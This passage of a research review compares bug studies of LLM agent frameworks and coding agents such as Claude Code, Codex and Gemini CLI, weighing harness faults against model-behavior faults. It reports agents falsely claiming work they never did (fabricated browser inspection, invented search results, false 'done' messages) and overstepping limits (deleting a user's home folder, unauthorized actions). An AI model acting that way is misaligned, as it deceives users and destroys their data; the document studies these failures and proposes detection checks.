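The studies differ more about symptoms than about causes. A crash or error message was the symptom in 54% of the bugs that Zhang and colleagues examined, followed by failure to start (11%) and unexpected output (10%). Crashes were also the most common effect in *When Agents Fail*, at 60.6% on Stack Overflow and 47.0% on GitHub. Xue and colleagues found incorrect functionality (30.7%) almost as often as crashes (31.8%). But Zhu and colleagues classified only 10% of their reports as crashes and 78% as functional errors, in which the system keeps running but does something wrong.

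Different definitions probably explain much of this difference. Zhang and colleagues count an error message from any internal component in the same category as a crash, while Zhu and colleagues describe a crash as a failure after which the agent can't continue its task. If a tool fails with an error message and the agent continues without the result, Zhang and colleagues could call it a crash and Zhu and colleagues a functional error. The choice of frameworks doesn't explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues studied CrewAI and LangChain, and in the collection of Zhang and colleagues, crashes or error messages were the symptom in 44% of the CrewAI bugs and 51% of those from LangChain and LangGraph.

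The 78% figure shows that many framework bugs leave the program running, and a developer who tests only for crashes could miss these. That doesn't mean most framework bugs are silent, because a functional error may well display a message.

### The exclusion of task-level failures

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels at which an agent can fail. A framework-level bug is a defect in the framework's own code. An application-level bug is a mistake by a developer using the framework, such as calling one of its functions incorrectly. Task-level failures, such as hallucinations (invented answers), can occur even when all the code works. The researchers kept only framework-level bugs.

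If the shop's assistant promised a customer ninety days to return the headphones when the limit in its prompt was thirty, the failure would not count. Even without this rule, it would be unlikely to appear in the data, because they include only bugs with a linked fix, and a maintainer can do little with a report about an invented returns policy except close it.

The researchers state that they aimed to classify bugs, not to estimate how common each kind is, so their percentages can't be used to compare faulty code with faulty model behavior. If users of these frameworks had met 409 bugs in the code and 40,000 invented answers, the study's figures would have been the same as if there had been no invented answers.

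The study includes some failures that involve a model's behavior, if the developers found a way to prevent them in code. Examples are Gemini's neglect of the earlier system messages and the models that continued planning. In SmolAgents-1481, a manager agent gave its final answer before it had collected all the results of searches it had started in parallel. A user could reasonably describe each of these as the model doing the wrong thing. The study therefore measures the distribution of faults that maintainers could and did fix in the framework.

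Research on tools has similar limits. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data through programs called MCP servers. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) names three sources of faults in systems that use MCP (the development kits, the models and the servers' own code) but studies only the third.

The two studies with a broader scope don't fill the gap. *When Agents Fail* classifies 5.9% of its Stack Overflow bugs and 2.3% of its GitHub bugs as model bugs. These are requests that the chosen model can't fulfill, such as asking a chat model for an image, so the mistake is usually the developer's choice of model. Incorrect output was the effect of 16.6% of the Stack Overflow bugs, but that describes the symptom, not the cause. Shah and colleagues recorded odd agent behavior as the symptom in 24 of 352 cases (6.8%).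 They, too, used only closed issues and accepted code changes.

Their survey gives some indication of what is missing. They asked 145 practitioners to rate how relevant each of 34 fault types was to their work. The average was 3.97 out of 5, and 122 of the 145 said the classification broadly matched their experience. But one respondent wrote that many failures were "cases where the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong", and the researchers give the example of an agent that reports success although its code doesn't compile. Others mentioned agents that misunderstood each other's messages or kept calling a service after the task was done. These individual comments can't show how often such things happen. The ratings don't measure frequency either. Faults in the underlying infrastructure were the largest of the study's four groups, with 155 of 370 faults, but received the lowest average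 rating, by a small margin.

Other researchers have studied bug reports from finished coding tools such as Codex and Gemini CLI. Chen and colleagues selected bugs that appear only when the model gives a particular response.

### Where the five studies agree

In all five collections, ordinary code and the connections between components account for more bugs than prompts or models do.

| Study | Two largest classes | Classes closest to prompts or the model |
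|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | General programming 52%, agent-specific 22% | Model-related 12%, prompts 2% |
| Shah and colleagues | Schema mismatches 28%, dependency drift 22% | Model interface instability 12% |
| Xue and colleagues | Code logic 38%, API misuse 25% | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | API misuse 33%, API incompatibility 22% | None |
| *When Agents Fail* (Stack Overflow) | Logic 23%, APIs and libraries 19% | Prompts 6%, model 6% |

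Whether ordinary programming errors or integration failures come first depends largely on how a team classifies a faulty call between components. Zhang and colleagues count API misuse inside a framework as general programming. Zhu and colleagues give API misuse its own category, which includes misunderstandings of how a framework is supposed to work. API misuse and API incompatibility together make up 55% of the reports in their study, so either integration failures or programming errors can form the majority, depending on where those reports are counted.

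Even the same team can get a different ranking of causes when it changes its sample and categories. Zhu and colleagues later extended their work to 5,669 bug reports from five frameworks. In a sample of 250 reports from each of four of these frameworks, misconfiguration was the most common cause, at 18.9%. API misuse accounted for 13.6%, down from 33% in their earlier work, and a new category for model output that the framework couldn't parse accounted for 9.4%. Faulty settings and interfaces were still the main problems overall.

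The five studies aren't independent. Three examined bugs in LangChain and three examined CrewAI, so some of the same bugs may appear in several collections. *When Agents Fail* doesn't draw on the frameworks' repositories, but most of the developers it covers were using the same frameworks. A newer study, *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026), adds evidence from different projects. It classified 833 discussions of faults from 473 repositories and found that the faults frequently arose where programs exchange messages, for example because of incompatible schemas or mishandled sessions.

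Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the frameworks share the same weaknesses by comparing the distributions of bugs in each pair, treating LangChain and LangGraph as one framework. They scored similarity as 1 − √JSD, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions lie from their average. Identical distributions score 1. The scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.88 for root causes and from 0.62 to 0.81 for the layers in which the bugs occurred. Frameworks with a high score can still differ widely in a single category. For example, model-related faults made up 19% of the bugs in AutoGen and 1% in CrewAI.

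The team then took 35 bugs and looked for equivalents in the other frameworks, either in existing reports or by adapting the code that triggered the original bug. For 16 of them (46%), at least one other framework had the same bug or a close variant. The team had favored bugs in features that the frameworks share, so the rate for all bugs is probably lower. They reported 11 of the cases to the frameworks' developers. In one, LangChain lost the details of tool calls when it saved a chat history, a bug the team had first seen in AutoGen. LangChain's maintainers acknowledged the bug but, instead of fixing it, recommended switching to a newer way of storing memory in LangGraph.

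## Bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI

Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are ready-made agents that run in a terminal, where they edit code and run commands for programmers. Most people who report bugs in these tools are using an agent, not building one, so they should be better placed than framework users to notice when the model does something wrong.

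*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,864 bug reports about the three tools and attributed 10% of the bugs to the model's logic or behavior.

### How the team selected and labeled the reports

The researchers started with issues labeled "bug" that maintainers had closed on the tools' public trackers by December 12, 2025. Two of them independently read all 6,051 issues and removed 2,187, or 36%. They discarded duplicates, reports about obsolete versions or abandoned features, test entries, and reports that described no real defect, such as user mistakes.

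| Tool | All issues | Closed bug reports | Reports studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,804 | 3,536 | 2,343 |
| Codex | 3,883 | 1,897 | 1,192 |
| Gemini CLI | 7,988 | 618 | 329 |

Claude Code accounts for 61% of the reports, so the overall percentages mostly describe that tool. The team removed duplicates, so a bug counts once even if it stopped thousands of people from working. On *Other Bug*, a form for reporting problems with Codex, OpenAI asks users to add a thumbs-up to an existing report instead of opening a new one.

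Three of the authors developed categories from a random sample of 200 reports per tool, then labeled the rest, adding categories where the existing ones didn't fit. They gave every report a type, a root cause, a symptom and a location within the tool.

The paper reports a high Cohen's kappa, 0.82, where it describes how the two readers decided which reports to keep, but it gives no separate figure for root causes. People may easily agree that a report is a duplicate and still disagree about whether the model or the harness caused a failure. The annotators also had to judge causes from error logs, command output and discussion threads, since they didn't reproduce the bugs.

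### Connections and settings

| Root cause | Bugs | Share | Most common subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| API and integration errors | 826 | 21.4% | API rejects a badly formed request (325) |
| Configuration and setup | 613 | 15.9% | Misconfigured tools or files (186) |
| User interaction and interface | 430 | 11.1% | Mishandled input or output (190) |
| Environment and platform compatibility | 404 | 10.5% | Limits of the operating system (154) |
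| AI logic and behavior | 385 | 10.0% | Ignored instructions (145) |
| Performance and resource limits | 313 | 8.1% | Memory or context window exceeded (163) |
| Command execution and parsing | 262 | 6.8% | Starting and stopping processes (95) |
| State and context management | 253 | 6.5% | Sessions not saved or restored (99) |
| Code and file handling | 218 | 5.6% | Losing track of a file's state (137) |
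| Permissions and security | 160 | 4.1% | Too few permissions (85) |

The top two causes account for 37.3% of the bugs. Zhang, Dai and colleagues conclude that these tools mainly suffer from engineering problems, not from flaws in the model's reasoning.

Of the 826 integration errors, 345 have little to do with language models and could occur in any program that depends on an online service. In 242 of them, an access key or login token was missing, expired or valid for the wrong service, and in the other 103 a network, proxy or VPN interfered with the connection. Without these 345 bugs, integration errors would make up 12.4% of the total, still more than AI logic.

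The configuration figure is less clear. The team removed reports that stemmed from users' configuration errors, yet the remaining bugs include 127 with missing or wrong environment variables, settings that programs read from the operating system. Presumably the annotators kept a report when the tool or its documentation had misled the user, and 64 of the 613 concern faulty documentation. If the team had excluded fewer of these reports, configuration would have accounted for a larger share of the bugs.

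The collection also includes reports that don't describe malfunctions. One Gemini CLI user asked for scroll bars because the tool cut lines from long output and replaced them with a note. The researchers counted this as a usability bug, although another team might have called it a feature request.

### What users saw, and where the bugs were

The most common symptoms match the most common causes fairly well. The top three symptoms were failed communication with an API or server (18.3% of the bugs), trouble with the terminal display or keyboard (14.0%), and commands that hung or didn't run properly (12.7%). Problems with the model's output came fifth, at 7.0%, just behind faulty file operations.

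Of those 271 output problems, 164 were wrong or misleading advice or code. In another 45, the tool reported doing something it hadn't done, and in 38 it changed more than the user had asked for. The remaining 24 were unintended responses, such as agreeing too readily, and harmful content. A further 151 bugs, which the researchers classified under usability, involved status messages that didn't match what had happened. A user who reads "done" when nothing has changed may not know whether the message came from the model or the harness.

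37.6% of the bugs were in tool invocation, the stage that interprets the model's tool calls, checks their arguments and passes them on. Another 25% were in command execution, where the agent compiles, tests or runs code. The user interface accounted for 16.3%, and the stage that assembles prompts for under 6%.

These locations are inferences, and some reports fit more than one. In one Codex bug, for example, the tool displayed a patch (a set of edits to a file) as text instead of applying it. The user would see the same thing whether the model wrote the patch as an ordinary message instead of calling the editing tool or the harness failed to recognize a correct call.

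The "LLM reasoning and planning" stage had only 246 bugs, or 6.4%. This isn't a count of the model's mistakes, because the researchers define the stage to include code that sends requests to the model, parses its answers and retries after errors. The annotators attributed 385 bugs to AI logic, so they must have located at least 139 of those elsewhere in the tool.

### Inside the "AI logic" category

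| Subcategory | Bugs | Share of all 3,864 |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't follow explicit instructions | 145 | 3.8% |
| Incorrect or misleading output | 122 | 3.2% |
| Wrong identification of a model or subscription | 80 | 2.1% |
| Invented features or APIs | 22 | 0.6% |
| Content filtering interferes with a task | 16 | 0.4% |

Two of these subcategories are only loosely about the model's behavior. A tool that misidentifies the user's subscription may have looked it up incorrectly, and a content filter can be a separate program that checks the model's text. The other three, with 145, 122 and 22 bugs, total 289, or 7.5% of all the bugs. This is the study's closest figure for model-behavior failures. Chen and colleagues, who used some of the same trackers, found that 8.4% of actively discussed issues depended on a particular response from the model, but they included failures that the harness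 could have prevented.

Some bugs in other categories may have started with the model. It may have written the command in some of the 45 cases of badly formatted arguments and the 23 of faulty shell syntax, and an agent can get stuck in a loop (29 cases) because the model keeps generating the same action. Counting all 97 would raise the share of model failures from 7.5% to 10.0%.

Errors in the opposite direction are also likely, because defects in the surrounding code can look like bad model behavior. In the fall of 2025, some Codex users got answers that switched languages mid-sentence. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report from OpenAI's Codex team, attributes this to a bug in constrained sampling, the code that limits which tokens the model may choose next. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Someone reading only the complaints would probably have classified them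 as incorrect output.

Anthropic had a larger case in the spring of 2026, after the period the study covers. Users complained that Claude had become worse, and some found it forgetful and repetitive. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes in its products:

- On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium so that users would wait less.
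- On March 26, it released code that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion happen again on every later turn, so the model lost its record of why it had taken earlier steps.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, along with a 25-word limit on text between tool calls. On one test, this lowered the scores of two models by 3%.

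In this report's terms, those are a configuration choice, a context bug and a prompt fault. Anthropic's engineers could inspect the code and run experiments, but still needed more than a week to find the cause of the forgetfulness. An annotator with only a bug report would have had little chance of classifying it correctly.

### Why Codex has a larger share than Claude Code

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
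|---|---|---|---|
| AI logic as the cause | 159 of 2,343 (6.8%) | 183 of 1,192 (15.4%) | 43 of 329 (13.1%) |
| Model output as the symptom | 112 (4.8%) | 132 (11.1%) | 27 (8.2%) |
| Configuration as the cause | 437 (18.7%) | 135 (11.3%) | 41 (12.5%) |
| Closed bug reports as a share of all issues | 24% | 49% | 8% |

AI logic caused more than twice as large a share of the bugs in Codex as in Claude Code. That gap is too large to be due to chance in a small sample, but the gap between Codex and Gemini CLI could be. Weighting the tools equally would raise AI logic's overall share of bugs from 10.0% to 11.7%.

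These are shares of bug reports, and nobody knows how many sessions produced them, so they don't show whether OpenAI's models behaved worse than Anthropic's. A tool's AI-logic share also falls when the tool has more bugs of other kinds, and Claude Code had relatively more configuration bugs than Codex. That explains only a little of the difference, because without configuration bugs the shares would be 8.3% for Claude Code and 17.3% for Codex.

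The mix of bugs within the AI-logic category could matter more, but the paper doesn't break down the five subcategories by tool. If all 96 bugs about subscriptions, model identification and content filters had come from Codex, its share of strictly behavioral bugs would be 7.3%, compared with 6.8% for Claude Code. Such an extreme split is unlikely, but a milder one could explain part of the gap.

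The study also draws different material from each tracker. Closed bug reports made up almost half of all Codex issues but only 8% of Gemini CLI issues. An April 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Issue Labeler* instructs a language model to label each new Codex issue as a bug, an enhancement or documentation, and to choose "bug" if unsure. The labeling model can then add "model-behavior" for complaints such as forgotten goals or invented details. Vague complaints about Codex's model would therefore tend to be labeled as bugs.

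Claude Code's maintainers may have done much the same. Good First Issue's index of open issues, *anthropics/claude-code*, lists a September 2026 report about the model's behavior that has both the "bug" label and a label for the model. Labeling can explain the gap only if the two companies labeled reports differently in 2025, and these later records can't show whether they did.

Timing is another possible explanation. Tibo describes public complaints about Codex growing around the launch of gpt-5-codex on September 15, 2025, three months before the study's cutoff. In late October, the team announced an investigation, encouraged users to send feedback and began sorting through more than 100 issues a day. This attention may have led people to report behavior they would otherwise have put up with. However, the improved feedback command had separate options for "bug" and "bad result", so it may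 have drawn some complaints away from the public tracker.

The investigation found several problems but no single large fault. Performance was slightly worse on some older hardware, and it declined when Codex compacted a conversation several times. The model itself also behaved awkwardly in some ways, such as deleting and recreating a file after failing to edit it. Complaints about Codex in those months therefore had several causes, and some of the study's 183 AI-logic bugs may well have begun in the hardware or the harness.

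### When a wrong answer counts as a bug

Zhang, Dai and colleagues exclude a model's inherent inaccuracies from their definition of functional bugs, writing that these "could not essentially be a bug" and are "rarely reported by users." They do count it as a bug when a tool consistently gives wrong output, or consistently misreads an instruction, across prompts with the same meaning.

Suppose a developer asks for a function that sorts customers by name, and the agent writes one that puts "Émile" after "Zoe". This is a functional bug if the agent makes the same mistake every time, and an inaccuracy if a second attempt gives the right order. The developer gets wrong code in both cases, but maintainers can investigate a failure that recurs.

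The rule is also hard to apply to a written report, because the annotators had to rely on what users wrote about whether a failure recurred. In a 2026 Claude Code report, *Opus 4.6 ignores document instructions, repeats failed solutions, and fabricates misleading self-diagnosis*, marlvinvu complained that the agent kept ignoring an 800-line document of instructions, even after rereading it four or five times. The user said this happened every time with the same prompt, which would make it a functional bug, but had deleted the conversation, so nobody else can check.

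Whether inaccuracy counts as a bug depends on the definition. This study can't show whether users rarely report it, because the data include only closed issues labeled as bugs. The researchers suspect that the 10% is partly a result of reporting bias. They suggest that developers tend to report failures that stop their work, and to tolerate or correct poor output that doesn't.

There are other reasons to expect that some failures go unreported. Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* describes invented information as a by-product of the limitations of current models, so a customer who reads it has little reason to file a bug. Other users complain in places other than bug trackers. In *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user found that Codex became much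 harder to control with GPT-5.4 and returned to normal with GPT-5.5, but couldn't tell whether the model had changed or something else had gone wrong. Logs can capture failures that nobody reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Vaughan, 2026) summarizes a study of moments when developers corrected the agent, drawn from 20,574 coding sessions.

The paper doesn't state how many of the 2,187 removed reports described inaccuracies. Keeping 485 such reports would have doubled the AI-logic share to 20%. Counting every removed report as a separate model failure would raise the share to 42.5%, but that is too high because many were duplicates or concerned old versions. None of these figures include failures that nobody reported to the tracker. The 10% is best read as the model's share of the problems that users reported and that both maintainers and researchers accepted as defects.

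### Security bugs

Only 66 of the bugs (1.7%) have security as their type, and the share is similar for all three tools, between 1.6% and 2.1%. The count is much higher under the other labels, since 128 bugs (3.3%) have a security problem as their symptom and 160 (4.1%) have permissions or security as their cause.

Much of the difference comes from security measures that were too strict or didn't work. Of the 160 bugs in the cause category, 85 arose because the tool had too few permissions and 48 because the operating system blocked an action. In 46 of the 128 with a security symptom, the tool couldn't properly use the computer's protected store of passwords. These bugs don't necessarily expose anyone to harm. The 1.7% counts only bugs that could allow unauthorized access, reveal data or cause unintended destruction. In one of them, Claude Code's installation instructions encouraged users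 to run commands with full administrator rights, which can destabilize a system or expose important files.

Each bug has only one type, so a bug that affects security may be counted under another type. The symptom labels include 41 unauthorized actions, 33 cases of access to files that should have been off limits, and 8 leaks of passwords or keys. These alone total 82, more than the 66 security bugs. Public trackers also miss many vulnerabilities, because companies usually ask people to report them privately so that attackers don't learn of them before a fix is ready. Users are also more likely to notice a frozen screen than an agent's access to a folder it shouldn't be able to read.

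Security bugs make up 1.7% of the total by number, but the study didn't measure how much harm bugs caused. These 66 bugs would account for 1.7% of the total harm if they were as harmful on average as the other bugs, and 63% if they were 100 times as harmful. The researchers call the potential consequences severe, but it's impossible to tell from their data which figure is closer to the truth.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated what its Codex lead, Thibault Sottiaux, called "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. According to the explanation quoted in Willison (2026), the deletions were most common when users had given Codex full access to their computers without a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, and then deleted the real home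 folder by mistake. A home folder usually holds most of a person's documents, so each report could mean the loss of years of work.

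## Bugs that appear only when the model answers in a particular way

Codex was able to delete a user's home folder only because the model wrote a mistaken command and nothing around the model stopped the command from running. In their study of the boundary between model and harness, Chen and colleagues call bugs "agent-reactive" if they appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness handles that response badly.

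A model's response can trigger a bug without being wrong. In Gemini CLI issue 3037, the model wrote a short message describing a code change and put part of it between backticks, as programmers often do with names from code. The harness passed the message to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The shell treats text between backticks as a command, so those words disappeared from the message. Without the backticks, the user would not have seen the bug.

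These bugs are hard to reproduce because a developer who repeats the user's steps may get a different response from the model and see nothing wrong.

### From 32,373 issues to 255

The researchers collected every issue filed up to April 2026 on the trackers of Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. They used keyword searches to remove feature requests and questions, then bugs that occur without any call to a model, such as failed installations. They also dropped issues with too little discussion to judge. Two of the researchers read the remaining 3,037 issues and decided whether each failure depended on a specific response from the model.

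| | Codex | Gemini CLI | LangChain | CrewAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All issues | 8,523 | 12,662 | 9,314 | 1,874 | 32,373 |
| Bug reports | 6,290 | 4,434 | 6,365 | 1,072 | 18,161 |
| Bugs that can reach a model call | 2,428 | 2,802 | 5,308 | 750 | 11,288 |
| With enough discussion | 963 | 1,201 | 545 | 328 | 3,037 |
| Agent-reactive | 82 | 90 | 47 | 36 | 255 |
| Agent-reactive, as a share of discussed bugs | 8.5% | 7.5% | 8.6% | 11.0% | 8.4% |

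The four shares are close enough that chance could explain the differences between them.

Each filter affects the 8.4%. The first may have removed some relevant complaints, since a user whose agent ignores instructions might well phrase the problem as a question. The second raises the percentage because it removes bugs that by definition can't be agent-reactive.

The effect of the discussion filter is harder to predict. To pass, a Codex or Gemini CLI issue needed either a linked code change or comments from at least three people other than its author. LangChain issues needed both, and only 10% passed, compared with 40% to 44% for the other projects. A crash with a distinctive error message probably attracts more comments than a wrong answer that one person received once, so the filter may remove many silent errors. But people may also argue at length about an agent's strange behavior and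 ignore a routine network fault.

If the undiscussed bugs in each project were agent-reactive at the same rate as the discussed ones, there would be about 957 agent-reactive bugs in all, or about 5% of the 18,161 bug reports. The 8.4% figure applies only to discussed bugs that can involve a model call.

The labels are also less certain than the exact counts make them look. The two authors developed their categories on a 5% sample, then split the remaining issues, so one person made the initial decision on most issues. They discussed uncertain cases. If agent-reactive bugs were as common in the sample as they were overall, it would contain only about 13 of them.

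### Silent errors and crashes

| Symptom | Codex | Gemini CLI | LangChain | CrewAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 56 | 33 | 5 | 14 | 108 (42%) |
| Crash | 2 | 23 | 37 | 9 | 71 (28%) |
| Error message in the output | 6 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 34 (13%) |
| Retry loop | 11 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 33 (13%) |
| Hang | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 (4%) |

Silent errors are the most common symptom overall, but only because of Codex, which has more than half of them. In the other three projects combined, crashes outnumber silent errors 69 to 52. The 108 silent errors are only 3.6% of the 3,037 discussed bugs, and they include only those that somebody noticed. To notice one, a user may have to compare the agent's answer with the log of its tool calls or the files on disk.

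Chen and colleagues count a failure as a crash if the user can't continue the session, even if the program is still running. In Gemini CLI issue 13292, Google's service rejected a request because the number of tool results in it didn't match the number of tool calls. Every later prompt in the session got the same error. Many people reported this bug, and maintainers collected the duplicates under this issue.

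In a retry loop, the agent keeps taking the same action or an equivalent one. This uses up paid tokens, and the failed attempts stay in the prompt, where they can affect later work. In a hang, the agent makes no visible progress. In Codex issue 4337, for example, the model ran an ordinary command that took too long. The harness stopped the main process but not a second process the command had started. The second process kept its output channel open, so the harness kept waiting for the output to end.

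### Eight behaviors that trigger the bugs

The researchers sorted the bugs by what the model did just before the failure. They also recorded whether developers merged a code change into the harness or attributed the problem to the model.

| What the model did | Bugs | Most common symptom | Harness change merged | Developer attributed it to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored task instructions | 67 | Silent error (54) | 11 | 22 |
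| Gave a tool unexpected arguments | 62 | Crash (19), retry loop (19) | 22 | 5 |
| Wrote output that didn't fit the parser's template | 49 | Crash (21) | 18 | 5 |
| Took a valid action that the harness couldn't manage | 23 | Crash (13) | 2 | 0 |
| Made a false statement about its work or the user's system | 20 | Silent error (18) | 1 | 5 |
| Returned an empty response | 12 | Error in output (5) | 1 | 1 |
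| Produced or retrieved too much text for the context | 11 | Crash (6) | 2 | 1 |
| Used a tool or argument name that doesn't exist | 11 | Crash (6) | 5 | 0 |

When a model ignores an instruction or invents a fact, its output is usually still well-formed text, so the harness does not reject it. These two behaviors account for 72 of the 108 silent errors.

The table also gives a rough range for the share of bugs caused by the model. Ignored instructions and false statements account for 87 of the 3,037 bugs (2.9%). Adding every other category except valid actions that the harness couldn't handle brings the total to 232 (7.6%). That total is too high because it includes cases like the backticks, and even the 87 may include bugs that have more to do with the prompt than with the model.

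Parser failures are the clearest example of a mismatch between two components. In LangChain issue 1358, a user connected an agent to flan-t5-xl, a small language model. LangChain's parser required each response to contain labels such as "Thought:" and "Action:", but the model replied with a polite offer of help, so the parser found no action and raised an error. The issue drew 124 thumbs-up reactions and 81 comments, more engagement than any other in the collection.

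In issue 1358, the model's reply would have been normal in a conversation, and the parser was correct for models that follow the template. To prevent such failures, LangChain advises developers to use tool calling or another structured-output method, write more precise formatting instructions, or switch to a more capable model. Any of these might have prevented the error, although the first changes the harness, the second the prompt, and the third the model.

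Template conflicts caused 23 of LangChain's 47 agent-reactive bugs and 16 of CrewAI's 36, but only 10 of the 172 in Codex and Gemini CLI. Users of the two frameworks can connect many different models, whereas OpenAI and Google develop their coding agents alongside their own models. Chen and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the difference in proportions.

### The same mistake in different harnesses

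A tool call with unexpected arguments can cause almost any of the symptoms, depending largely on which part of the harness catches the problem and what that part does next.

| Symptom after unexpected tool arguments | LangChain | Gemini CLI | CrewAI | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Retry loop | 0 | 13 | 0 | 6 |
| Error message in the output | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Silent error | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
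| Hang | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 29 | 7 | 14 |

In LangChain, the code around a tool often passes the tool's error upward, which stops the whole agent. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model as a new observation so the model can correct its call. CrewAI often shows the raw Python error as if it were the tool's output.

Suppose the shop's assistant from earlier calls the "open return" function with "last week's order" where the function needs a number. A harness that works like LangChain's would end the conversation. One like Gemini CLI's would send the error back to the model, which might look up the number or try another phrase, such as "the order from last week". A CrewAI-style assistant might show the customer a line of Python. The model made the same mistake in all three cases, but an annotator who sorts bugs by symptom would put them in different classes.

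Returning the error to the model is probably the best of the three, since many errors are easy to correct, but it can fail badly. In Gemini CLI issue 5629, a user asked for an edit to a file. The editing tool needs an exact copy of the text it will replace, and the model's copy didn't match the file. The tool reported zero matches, the model reread the file, and its next copy was wrong in the same way. This repeated until the agent reached its step limit or the user closed the session. A harness that counted identical failures could have stopped much sooner.

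If the model fixes its call on the second attempt, the user sees a working agent and has nothing to report, so successful corrections don't appear in the tracker. The 13 retry loops in Gemini CLI therefore don't show that returning errors to the model usually fails.

### Four issues in detail

Codex issue 13491 describes a case of recursive delegation. A Codex agent acting as an orchestrator, which divides a job among sub-agents, started a sub-agent with a setting that copies the orchestrator's conversation to it. The harness added a message instructing the sub-agent to treat the next user message as its own task. The sub-agent did not follow this instruction. It continued in the orchestrator's role and tried to start sub-agents of its own.

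The researchers classify this as ignoring instructions, but the sub-agent had also received a long conversation in which delegating was the right thing to do. A later change to Codex, *Add MultiAgentV2 root and subagent context hints*, gives main agents and sub-agents separate instructions. In it, jif-oai explains that a copied conversation can expose a sub-agent to outdated or conflicting guidance meant for its parent. Given this explanation, one could reasonably classify the bug under prompt and context instead.

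Codex also has a limit that applies whatever the model does. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide for Codex users, by default a main agent can start sub-agents, but those sub-agents can't start others. The guide warns that raising the limit can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated rounds of new agents. The limit stops the recursion, but a confused sub-agent might still neglect its task.

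In Codex issue 5957, an agent working on a Java project had edited several files when its context window filled up. The harness compacted the conversation, but the summary left out the edits. The agent then wrote a new plan, as if it had just started, and waited for the user. The user got no warning and could easily have mistaken the pause for the end of the job.

This bug is listed under context overflow. Tibo explains that the harness prompts the model to summarize the conversation, clears the context and starts again with the summary as the first message. It's hard to tell whether the fault lies with the model or the harness, because the model may have left out something important, or the harness may have prompted it for the wrong kind of summary.

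Many Codex users face this risk. In SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington collection of coding-agent sessions, 17.4% of 2,739 Codex sessions included at least one compaction, compared with 4.4% of 5,319 Claude sessions. Those Codex sessions averaged about four compactions each. Most compactions lose nothing that the user would miss, so these figures aren't failure rates.

OpenAI has worked on both the harness and the model. The Codex team changed the harness to avoid summarizing earlier summaries, and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a safety report published with that model, describes it as the company's first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. In *Automatic compaction does not trigger task-state recovery*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a similar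 loss of progress. Codex recovered once asked to review its earlier work and the current files, so evidently much of the missing information was still available. The user wants the harness to start such a review automatically.

In Codex issue 6562, an agent reported that it had started a web application, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected a request. The user had never given it access to the tools for this, and the harness had no record of such calls. The report plausibly described how a programmer would check the work, so only someone who looked at the harness's log or the permissions would know that the agent had not checked anything.

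Similarly, in CrewAI issue 3154, an agent with a web search tool produced text that looked like search results without running a search. In both cases the false statement came from the model, so both are model-behavior failures by almost any definition.

A harness could help users catch an agent's false claims about its work, since it records every tool call. Chen and colleagues recommend developing automatic checks that compare an agent's claims with that record. Such a check could easily detect that an agent reported running tests when it had run no commands. It would be harder to check a claim that everything worked when the agent had run one test, because someone would have to decide what that test proved.

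In CrewAI issue 668, mentioned earlier, the model called a tool for questioning a coworker without naming the coworker. The harness set the name to None, Python's empty value, and the tool failed when it tried to check how the name began. The error message didn't indicate that a name was missing. Users shared workarounds in the discussion, but these helped only some people.

Checking for the name first would have given the user a clearer error, but it wouldn't necessarily have made delegation work. In a thread on CrewAI's forum, *Coworker mentioned not found*, a user's manager agent did supply a name, "Market Research Analyst". CrewAI rejected it with a readable message listing the permitted coworkers, but the list contained only the manager itself. The model had apparently filled in the argument as intended, and the fault was probably in the user's setup or in the CrewAI code that builds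 the list.

### Who should make the repair

Users and developers often approach these bugs differently. In 168 of the 255 issues (66%), a user either wrote a code change for the harness or complained about it. Only 7 issues contained a complaint about the model alone. Developers merged a harness change in 62 cases (24%) and said the model should be improved in 39 (15%). In another 116 (46%), they joined the discussion but didn't settle where the fix belonged, and in 38 (15%) they didn't respond.

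The 66% doesn't show that users are right about the cause, or even that they blame the harness. Users can edit the harness of an open-source agent but can't retrain GPT or Gemini, so a user who wants to help will work on the harness whatever the cause. The researchers also raised the figure by requiring a linked code change for every issue from LangChain and CrewAI, which together supply 83 of the 255 issues. This makes proposed repairs look more common than they are among agent-reactive bugs in general.

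Users had written code changes for 114 of the issues. Developers merged a harness change in 43 of those and attributed the problem to the model in four more. It's hard to accept a fix for a failure that nobody can reproduce, and the other 67 had no clear outcome. Some developers asked for more information or improvements, and some closed old proposals or left them to automated maintenance programs.

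Developers openly disagreed with users in only 19 issues (7%), blaming the model after a user had proposed a harness repair or complained about the harness. Ten of these issues concerned ignored instructions.

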